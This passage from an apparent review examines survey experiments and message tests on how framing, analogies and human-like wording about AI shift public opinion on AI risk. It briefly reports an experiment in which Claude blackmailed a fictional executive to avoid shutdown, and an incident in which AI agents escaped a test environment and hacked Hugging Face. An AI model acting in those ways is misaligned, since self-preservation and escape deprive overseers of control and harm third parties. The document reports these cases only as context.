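| Comparison | People who read human-like wording | People who read plainer wording | Smallest d detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
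| LLMs | 175 | 162 | 0.31 |
| Recommendation systems | 191 | 190 | 0.29 |
| Both combined | 366 | 352 | 0.21 |

Metaphorical words had an average effect of 0.04 in political experiments, and averages for metaphor in general were between 0.1 and 0.2. Even the combined groups were therefore too small to detect a typical effect reliably. For questions that participants answered twice, the study was probably more sensitive than the table indicates, because most people give similar answers both times, so the changes vary less than the answers.

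For the question about society, the true effect of human-like wording probably lies between −0.08 and 0.13 points on the five-point scale. That rules out a large effect but not a small one. Hou and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and add that small effects could matter if millions of people encounter such language every day.

Participants' familiarity with the wording may also have made an effect harder to find. Almost 90 percent had used a chatbot, and they had presumably read many times that AI "thinks" or "understands". The plainer articles also kept standard terms such as "neural network" and "machine learning", which compare software to a brain or a pupil. The experiment shows the effect of removing most of the human-like language from an article, which is the choice journalists and campaigners face, but it can't show what people would believe if they had never come across such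 language.

### The "Doomsday" text

Hou and colleagues also tested whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind, since a finding of no effect would mean little if it couldn't. They gave another group, 97 people after exclusions, a set of alarming articles called "Doomsday". After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society, with the average falling from 2.25 to 1.85 (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change). They also had less confidence in safety testing.

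This text includes the comparison advocates most want to know about, that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", and tells the story of a Soviet officer who prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. But the nuclear passages are a small part of the text. It also explains how AI systems might deceive people or seek power, and describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. It includes a news article about Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about the technology he had helped create. Participants read the analogy, the arguments and a famous scientist's warning together, so the experiment can't show which of them worried people.

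The researchers also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' own earlier answers. This is a problem for responsibility, loss of control and safety testing, because the questions on those topics changed between the surveys. The researchers first asked whether safety testing can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm, and later asked whether it can prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. A lower score in the second survey might therefore mean only that people thought the second set of goals was harder to achieve.

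The questions about losing control show how misleading this can be. The first survey asked whether people agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The second included the statement that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, even among people who had just read about AI that resists being shut down.

Comparing the Doomsday readers with the other four groups helps to avoid the problem. All five groups answered the same questions before and after, so any effect of the new questions should be similar for everyone. The table shows how the average answers changed, on five-point scales.

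| Topic | Doomsday readers | The other four groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Compared with the average of the other groups, the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point more negative on each of the first two topics. They also seem to have become more worried about losing control, by about 0.4 points, although a before-and-after comparison suggests the opposite. The 0.4-point gap is less certain because it shrinks to about 0.2 points when the comparison includes only the people who read about LLMs. Hou and colleagues didn't publish a test of these differences, but the differences make it more likely that the text itself changed opinions.

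The researchers found moderate evidence that the text did not change how much responsibility people assign to users or developers, or their overall expectations about AI replacing human work. The scenarios about responsibility differed between the surveys, but responsibility ratings also changed little in the other four groups, so the new scenarios probably didn't hide an effect. Everyone answered right after reading, when the blackmail story was fresh and many had probably guessed what the study was about.

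To isolate the nuclear comparison, researchers would need a second version of the text that states the danger in plain words instead.

### Beliefs about AI and opinions about risk

These experiments suggest that a description can change what people think AI is more easily than what they think should be done about it. The companion video changed beliefs about the minds of LLMs in two samples, while people's reliance on Theta stayed almost the same. Human-like wording had no clear effect on opinions about safety testing, loss of control or responsibility. Similarly, the political meta-analysis found that metaphorical words affected beliefs more than attitudes.

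A plausible reason is that a video presenting an LLM as a companion bears directly on whether it can reason or have intentions, but only indirectly on how risky it is. Viewers still have to decide whether a machine that reasons is more dangerous or more useful, and opposite answers could cancel out in the average.

The video experiments and the article experiment differed in what they changed as well as what they measured. Chen and colleagues changed what a video said about LLMs, while Hou and colleagues changed the wording of articles but kept their content. Human-like wording might not have changed beliefs about mental capacities either, and the companion video might have changed opinions about risk, which Chen and colleagues didn't measure. Neither study measured support for a particular law or treaty. Researchers could settle much of this by showing people the videos and the edited articles,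 then asking everyone both sets of questions and one about regulation.

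## Survey experiments on messages about AI risk

In several survey experiments, people read a message about AI and then said whether they wanted the technology developed, funded or regulated. Most of these experiments tested whole messages, so they can't show whether a metaphor or analogy in a warning has its own effect.

### An arms race with China

An early experiment of this kind used one of the most common comparisons for AI, the arms race. It appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion by Zhang and Dafoe. GovAI is a research group on AI governance, then at the University of Oxford. The researchers randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons,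 cyber operations and propaganda. One group read nothing else. The other three also read one of these messages, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

- **Stay ahead.** The US government should invest much more in AI and work with technology companies on military systems. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compares China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks.** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they don't fully understand or control, which could cause catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the most likely cause of a third world war.
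- **Common humanity.** This message repeats the warning about accidents word for word, but replaces Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and adds that researchers can create AI for the good of the world.

Participants then rated their agreement with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows GovAI's weighted results, including "I don't know" answers in the totals.

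| Message | Agree with military investment | Disagree with it | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

GovAI concluded that the messages did little to change people's preferences, with one exception. The war-risks message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", but the share of people who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points. The 27 percent seems to be the fall in the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Leaving out the people who didn't know, the published answers give an average of about 0.62 without the message and 0.43 with it. If the same answers had been numbered from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.62 and 3.43, a fall of 5 percent. The effect size d is about 0.16 on both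 scales.

Even this small effect is uncertain. The researchers tested three messages on two questions, and if none of the messages had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result among the six comparisons would still be roughly one in four.

The stay-ahead message contains a nuclear analogy, but it did not increase people's support for military investment. Perhaps the introduction had already persuaded them, since everyone had just read that China was spending billions on AI weapons. The war-risks and common-humanity messages differ only in their endings, and their average scores for military investment were 0.43 and 0.61, a difference about as large as its margin of error. If the difference is real, the warning they share cannot explain it. Musk's celebrity, his mention of a world war, or the hopeful end of Hawking's quotation might, but the experiment can't separate these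 because the speaker and the quotation changed together.

Many people saw no conflict between the two policies. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among people who read about war risks and −0.06 among those who read only the introduction. GovAI took this difference as a sign that the message made people see a trade-off, but with about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

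The main limitation for studying metaphor is that all four groups read the words "arms race", and both policy questions mentioned an arms race again. The experiment therefore tested the effect of arguments about an arms race, not of the term itself. Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers varied a simpler label, asking whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. More than 80 percent agreed with the "AI" and "robots" versions, and the choice of label had no detectable effect.

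### Race language since 2019

Race language has become more important in American politics since that survey. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians cite the race with China to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, for example, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules.

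Polls are mixed on whether the public accepts this argument. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of AI as a competition for dominance. But in an April 2026 poll, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. These opinions are compatible, since someone may value American leadership but value safety more.

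Neither result shows that race language changes opinion. People may agree with the White House because they have heard its argument, or because they already distrusted China. To find out whether mentioning China reduces support for strict rules, a polling company would have to leave China out of the question for a random half of its sample.

The only later randomised tests of race language seem to be small pilots. The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes one in which 42 people estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. They came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that China has made a breakthrough in AI. Two other pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, tried a similar crisis scenario and a series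 of questions about who could be trusted with superintelligent AI. Neither detectably changed attitudes to cooperation.

With about 20 people per group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.9, which is more than five times the effect of GovAI's war-risks message. These pilots can help a researcher improve the wording of a scenario, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it works. The LessWrong readers had also thought about AI far more than most people, and they estimated how likely cooperation was, not how much they wanted it.

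### One-sentence warnings and film robots

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested much shorter messages on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read that, according to some people, AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

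The researchers call the warning a "Pandora's box" frame, but participants never saw those words, so the experiment is not evidence about the Pandora metaphor. The warning is an emphasis frame with a metaphorical name, like many of the "metaphorical concepts" in the political meta-analysis.

Participants answered questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means the most support.

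| Message | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits | 2.59 |
| Benefits and dangers | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Dangers | 2.41 |

Readers of the positive sentence supported AI more than readers of the warning did (d = 0.17), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Support among readers of the warning was 0.09 points lower than in the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.12. The warning may therefore have had no effect or lowered support by as much as 0.2 points.

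The researchers also varied the pictures accompanying the text. People saw either no picture or pictures of virtual assistants (an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo), friendly-looking real robots, or menacing AIs from films. The film pictures included a Terminator robot and the logo of Skynet, the system that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. These pictures come close to an analogy, because they suggest that real AI is something like Skynet. The choice of picture had no detectable effect by itself.

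The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film AIs, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read about benefits and saw the virtual assistants. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI can interpret a picture more easily when the text points the same way. The effect is probably smaller than this half-point gap, which is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. The averages of 16 groups that size would typically spread over about 0.3 points by chance alone.

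### Articles about benefits and risks

The effects in 2020 may have been weak partly because a single sentence is too short. An experiment funded by Georgia State University in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described how it could harm them. The risks were mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and pupils never learning to write.

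The control group read only a definition of AI. Compared with that group, on scales from 1 to 7:

- readers of the risk article expected worse effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life, by 0.80 points, while readers of the benefit article expected better ones, by 0.40
- readers of the risk article supported the further development of AI less, by 0.67 points, while readers of the benefit article supported it more, by 0.24
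- readers of the risk article thought federal regulation more important, by 0.21 points, while the benefit article made no detectable difference

The risk article clearly had more influence than Bingaman's one-sentence warning, and it affected expectations about AI almost four times as much as it affected opinions about regulation. The political meta-analysis found a similar pattern, but here it may arise because people who already think regulation is very important can't move much higher on the scale.

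The comparison with the control group has a weakness, though, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the other two. If the groups started out the same size, about a third of the people assigned to an article were removed. Those who remained were presumably more patient and interested than the average member of the control group, so some of the differences may have existed before anyone read an article. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the researchers removed skimmers from both groups. Those groups differed by 1.2 points in their expectations about AI.

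A longer text also contains more arguments. The researchers deliberately combined several in each article, and they acknowledge that they can't say which had an effect. Most of the effect could have come from the warning about surveillance or the one about jobs.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments on 10,800 people, the largest experiments discussed here. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

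Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about its immediate harms, and a third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

The researchers asked whether AI can cause a certain kind of harm, how likely that harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers compared with the control group. The adjusted p-values allow for the number of tests, since the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

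| Question | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harm? | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely is immediate harm? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
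| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large would its impact be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In both experiments that used the five-point scale, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was smaller on the ten-point scale, at 0.31 points, or about 3 percent of the scale's range, compared with 0.25 points, or 6 percent, on the five-point scale. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of around 1.2, which would be typical, the effect size (Cohen's d) was slightly more than 0.2.

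The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. The researchers came to suspect that people were mixing up likelihood and impact when they answered, so in May they asked about the two separately. All the numerical effects they report on existential risk concern capability. People can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without worrying about one, so these effects are less direct evidence that the headlines made people *expect* a catastrophe.

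One result favours the critics. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The June experiment was designed partly to check such findings, and its estimate was slightly positive. The June estimates on the ten-point scale are fairly precise, since the published p-values imply margins of error below 0.3 points. The three June estimates for immediate harms are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

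Warnings of catastrophe may make people slightly more worried about AI in general, as they did in the February experiment. Immediate harms remained participants' main concern even after they read about existential threats. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms.

These ratings are a limited test of distraction, because people can raise one rating without lowering another. But a legislature with time for only one AI bill this year, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, says the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked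 people to rank risks and, in May, asked about their support for AI policies, but their article covers only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

As with the Doomsday text that Hou and colleagues used, it isn't clear which part of the headlines changed people's beliefs.

### "It's not nuclear war bad"

A comparison may also give people a reason to reject a warning they would otherwise accept. Reactions to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, provide some evidence of this. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about the statement, 59 percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

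The most common objection, which 36 percent of them made, was that other problems mattered more. Many of these people objected to the comparison itself. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up problems that the statement doesn't mention, especially climate change. Younger people in this group were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43 percent versus 28 percent).

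Other objections included that AI would not cause extinction (23 percent of those who disagreed) and that it was not a threat yet (22 percent). Respondents could make more than one objection. Some who rejected extinction still worried about other uses of AI, such as governments turning it on their own citizens. They may have disagreed because of the word "extinction" rather than the mention of nuclear war.

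The 36 percent amounts to about 123 people, or 11 percent of everyone in the follow-up survey, and only some of them objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. Their comments don't prove that the comparison changed their minds. As Rethink Priorities points out, people often explain their opinions after the fact, and someone who thinks AI is harmless will find a reason to disagree with almost any warning about it. Some may also have rejected the ranking but still supported action on AI.

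Another limitation is that the researchers systematically analysed only the comments of people who disagreed, so they could find people whom the comparison had put off but not people whom it had persuaded. For example, someone who had never thought of AI as a serious danger might have agreed because the statement mentioned it alongside nuclear war.

Most importantly, everyone read the same sentence, so the survey can't show whether the comparison raises or lowers agreement. To test that, researchers would have to give a random half of participants a version that stops after "global priority". Rethink Priorities called for experiments on whether messages do better with or without mentioning extinction and other priorities.

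Comparing results from separate surveys is no substitute for an experiment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper about an event at Harvard University, cites two other surveys that used the same sentence. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Even the two national figures, 59 and 70 percent, differ by 11 points with no change in wording, perhaps because of differences in who took part or which answers they could choose. That gap is larger than the effect of most metaphors in experiments. If only one of the two national polls had mentioned nuclear war, readers could easily have mistaken the gap for the effect of the comparison.

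The objection that AI is less serious than nuclear war predates 2023. In GovAI's survey, people rated the impact of 15 global risks, giving average scores of 2.29 to harmful consequences of AI, 2.69 to the spread of infectious diseases and 3.04 to weapons of mass destruction. Comparing AI to something people fear more might raise their estimate of the risk from AI, or it might make the speaker seem to be exaggerating. We can't tell from the experiments so far which happens more often.

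### The missing test of analogies

Researchers could test whether analogies change what people think about AI risk by giving people warnings that differ only in the analogy. Some would read that AI is like nuclear weapons, others that it is like a pandemic, climate change or tobacco. A brief search of the web and research preprints on 4 December 2026 found no such experiment. The nuclear analogy, the subject of Hatz's review, has apparently never been publicly tested directly against another analogy. An unpublished test, or a published one under an unexpected title, may well exist.

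The experiments on whole messages can't fill this gap. Suppose a leaflet describes the dangers of AI, compares them to nuclear weapons and raises support for a treaty from 50 to 58 percent. The description might account for all 8 points and the comparison for none. The description alone might have raised support by 12 points, and the comparison might have lowered it by 4 because some readers found it exaggerated. Or the description might have added 3 points and the comparison 5. All three possibilities produce the same result but lead to different advice about what to print in the next leaflet.

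Comparing effects across studies doesn't help either. Bingaman's warning and the Georgia State article differ in length and in the dangers they mention, and the studies differ in year, sample and rating scale. Any of these differences could explain why the article had the larger effect. The same problem would arise in comparing a pandemic message from one study with a nuclear message from another.

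A useful experiment would need at least five versions of one text, four with an analogy and one that describes the danger just as severely in plain words. Researchers could have a separate group rate how severe each version sounds, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with crime.

The questions would also have to match the policies each analogy suggests. Pandemics suggest monitoring and preparation, and climate change suggests limits that countries agree on. The history of tobacco is largely about companies that hid what they knew, so that analogy might increase support for lawsuits and warning labels but have little effect on support for a treaty.

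Such an experiment would be large but realistic. If researchers recruited as many people as Hoes and Gilardi did and divided them into five equal groups, each group would have 2,160 people. By the formula for ratings, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of about 0.09 between any two groups, before adjusting for multiple comparisons. That is enough to detect the average effect of political metaphors (0.11), but not enough to reliably detect the average effect of metaphorical words alone (0.04).

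## Focus groups and message tests run by advocates

Advocacy groups and the agencies they hire run quicker tests because campaigners who need a leaflet next month can't wait for an experiment with five versions and thousands of participants. In a rating test, people compare several messages and choose the ones they find most convincing. In a dial test, members of a small group turn dials up or down while a script plays, and software plots their average response over the course of the script.

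Focus groups and message tests show which messages appeal to people, but those may not be the messages that change their minds. A worker who already fears losing her job to AI will probably pick a warning about jobs as the most convincing, even though it only repeats what she already thinks. A warning about extinction may seem far-fetched to her and still leave her slightly more worried. Detecting that effect requires a control group, which most message tests lack.

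The organisations behind these tests have good reason to find out which messages fail, but their goals influence which messages they test, what they count as success and which results they publish.

### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want a public movement that presses for regulation, so they had no obvious wish for extinction warnings to fail. But they also argue at length in the paper, on psychological grounds, that such warnings don't work.

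On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and people picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they may give every message a high mark. In its simplest form, a message's score is

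score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times would score 0.2. A message would score zero if people chose it as the most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people tended to reject those about inequality, mental health and existential risk, which came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

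The scores only rank the messages against each other. Respondents pick one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the average score is about zero whether all 18 messages would move people to act or none would. The low score for existential risk is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe.

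With three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also lower the average. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero.

Jobs came first in a test of which themes would make people act, but nobody in the test had to sign or write anything. The focus group findings fit poorly with that result, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

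A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British non-profit that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, the researchers had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index apparently sets the most motivating harm at 100, so the scores aren't percentages of people willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post, written by a technology founder, uses these results to argue that campaigners should start with concrete harms.

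Extinction came last in both studies, which makes that finding more credible, but jobs did much better in the American test than in the British trial. Environmental harm, which came first in Britain, was not among the six American themes, so the two studies can't be compared on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons warnings of extinction do badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI.

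The third reason is relevant to analogies. The researchers cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a story about an enormous threat that did influence the public. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, comparing AI to nuclear weapons might make the danger from AI easier to imagine. It might equally remind people that AI has not caused a comparable disaster. Their test compared themes, so it can't settle the question.

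### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The research firm ran them on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The report doesn't name a client, but the firm was clearly looking for the best way to argue for AI regulation, since it calls its main script "pro-safety" and the optimistic script the "opposition".

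The script for the July round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The difference may be due to the speakers rather than the warning.

Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that people needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risks seemed plausible.

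This may be true, but comparing the two rounds is not a controlled test. Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had drawn little response, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. It also added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. The second round took place two to three weeks later, after more news about AI, and its participants may have differed from those in July. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers can't tell what "sizable" means.

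Engagious could have made a fair comparison by randomly assigning people in the same week to hear about either the executives or the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged. Even that would not test metaphor, because listeners would learn new facts from the account of the incident.

In the first round, participants also supported six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If this holds for the wider public, whether a comparison frightens people may make little difference to their support for such policies. Conservative participants were more receptive to these specific policies than to "more regulation" in general.

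### The films people thought of

After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had partly prompted them by mentioning "science fiction" and "Hollywood", as Engagious points out, but the participants chose the titles themselves.

People who hear a warning about AI may therefore think of their own analogy even when the message contains none. Spellman and Holyoak noted that surface features strongly influence which case people recall, and the advocate can't control which one it is. Someone who thinks of *Terminator* may imagine a war against machines, while someone who thinks of HAL, the computer in *2001* that kills most of a spaceship's crew, may conclude that people shouldn't put a computer in charge of things they can't do without.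 Either film may also give people a reason to dismiss the warning as fiction.

This complicates the ideal experiment. Some readers of a control version that describes the danger without an analogy will still think of *Terminator*. If many do, adding an analogy will seem to have little effect because it replaces one comparison with another. Researchers could ask participants afterwards what the text reminded them of and check whether the answers differ between versions.

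### Stories about a single victim

A randomised experiment supports Engagious's view that concrete cases are persuasive. In it, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one harm, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but more after the single-victim versions.

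Participants found those versions more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed their advantage to this, though sympathy for the victim could also explain it.

The most compelling story was about someone killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. Unlike the others, it was an invented future case. Engagious concluded from this that a harm may not need to have happened already, as long as people can picture someone suffering it. The researchers also suggested that advocates use analogies that are easy to imagine, but they had not tested any.

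### The case against unstoppable and human-like AI

Some communication researchers think vivid images of rogue machines do more harm than good. Kendall-Taylor (2026), who heads the non-profit FrameWorks Institute, argues in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that advocates of regulation undermine their cause when they describe AI as unstoppable or human-like.

One of his examples is Senator Chris Van Hollen, who said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the "rushing stream" of risks from AI. People who accept the metaphor may see no point in trying to legislate, because laws can't stop a river. Kendall-Taylor makes the same objection to promises of inevitable prosperity and to predictions that AI will kill everyone.

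He objects to human-like language because it suggests the wrong remedy. He writes that when policymakers talked about the Hugging Face agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*, they were drawn to measures such as keeping the agents out or punishing them. If people see AI as a product, they will look at the company that made it and at the rules it has to follow. The crime experiments were based on the same reasoning, but the effect was small and hard to replicate.

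Kendall-Taylor says his institute has studied how Americans think about AI since 2022 and has found messages that work across party lines. The project grew out of a partnership with the MacArthur Foundation, which FrameWorks Institute (2021) describes as part of the foundation's programme on technology in the public interest. In an interview with Response-ability.tech (*Nat Kendall-Taylor*), he explained that foundation-funded groups working on issues such as facial recognition were struggling to get their message across. The research was therefore mainly about bias and social justice, and only incidentally about machines escaping human control.

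### How FrameWorks tested its metaphors

The recommendations appear in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), and a separate methods supplement prints the texts participants read. The researchers began with 50 short interviews over Zoom. They asked people open questions about AI, showed them a metaphor and then explored whether it had led them to think in new ways. The seven candidate metaphors compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a predictable film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood.

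Interviews like these can show whether people understand a metaphor, which a survey average can't. People easily saw that AI might boost the biases in its data as an amplifier boosts sound, and some proposed remedies such as regulation or better training for programmers. But if an interviewer explains that AI is biased and then asks what to do about it, people are likely to suggest remedies for bias even without the amplifier metaphor.

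The researchers then ran three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. They randomly assigned people either to read one of 32 short messages for at least 30 seconds or to read no message. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.26. The table shows the FrameWorks Institute's published results for its two recommended metaphors.

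| Message | Belief | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% (significant) |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99% (significant) |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% (marginal) |

Both echo messages contain the metaphor, but only the one that also included a complaint about the power of a few had a clear effect. The complaint may have caused that effect, perhaps on its own, and there was no matching message with the complaint in plain words. The researchers did write almost identical messages with "amplify" in place of "echo", but they published no direct comparison between the two versions.

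FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, suggests the line "AI echoes what already exists in society". The suggested wording goes on to mention injustice but not the powerful, so it is closer to the message that had no clear effect.

The published results are also selective. The surveys included questions about policies such as independent audits and limits on data collection, but the graphs show only beliefs about bias and about whether AI needs humans. The graphs also leave out two metaphors, which described AI as shredding data or mining it. With 32 messages and several outcomes, a few significant differences would turn up by chance even if no message had any effect.

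The main gap in the evidence for Kendall-Taylor's argument is that none of the 32 messages described AI as unstoppable or human-like, so the experiments can't show that such language weakens support for regulation. The closest evidence comes from two messages about the people who design, test and use AI, which reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 percent. Telling people about human involvement evidently makes them a little more aware of it, but it may not make them want more regulation. Hou and colleagues found no clear effect when they removed most of the human-like wording from articles about AI.

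The institute also recommends telling people that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and group discussions, this seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI might take over, and they turned to harms they thought humans could control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants the public to concentrate on bias and injustice. A campaigner who believes that people could lose control of AI would call it a failure, since an AI system might be dangerous without being conscious. A message test can't show which risks are real, so whether the advice seems good depends on which ones a person believes in.

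Most of this evidence is also old. According to the supplement, the three experiments took place between July 2022 and March 2023. The last round of interviews was in August 2024, two years before dial-test participants were hearing about AI agents that hacked a company.

### Asking people before and after

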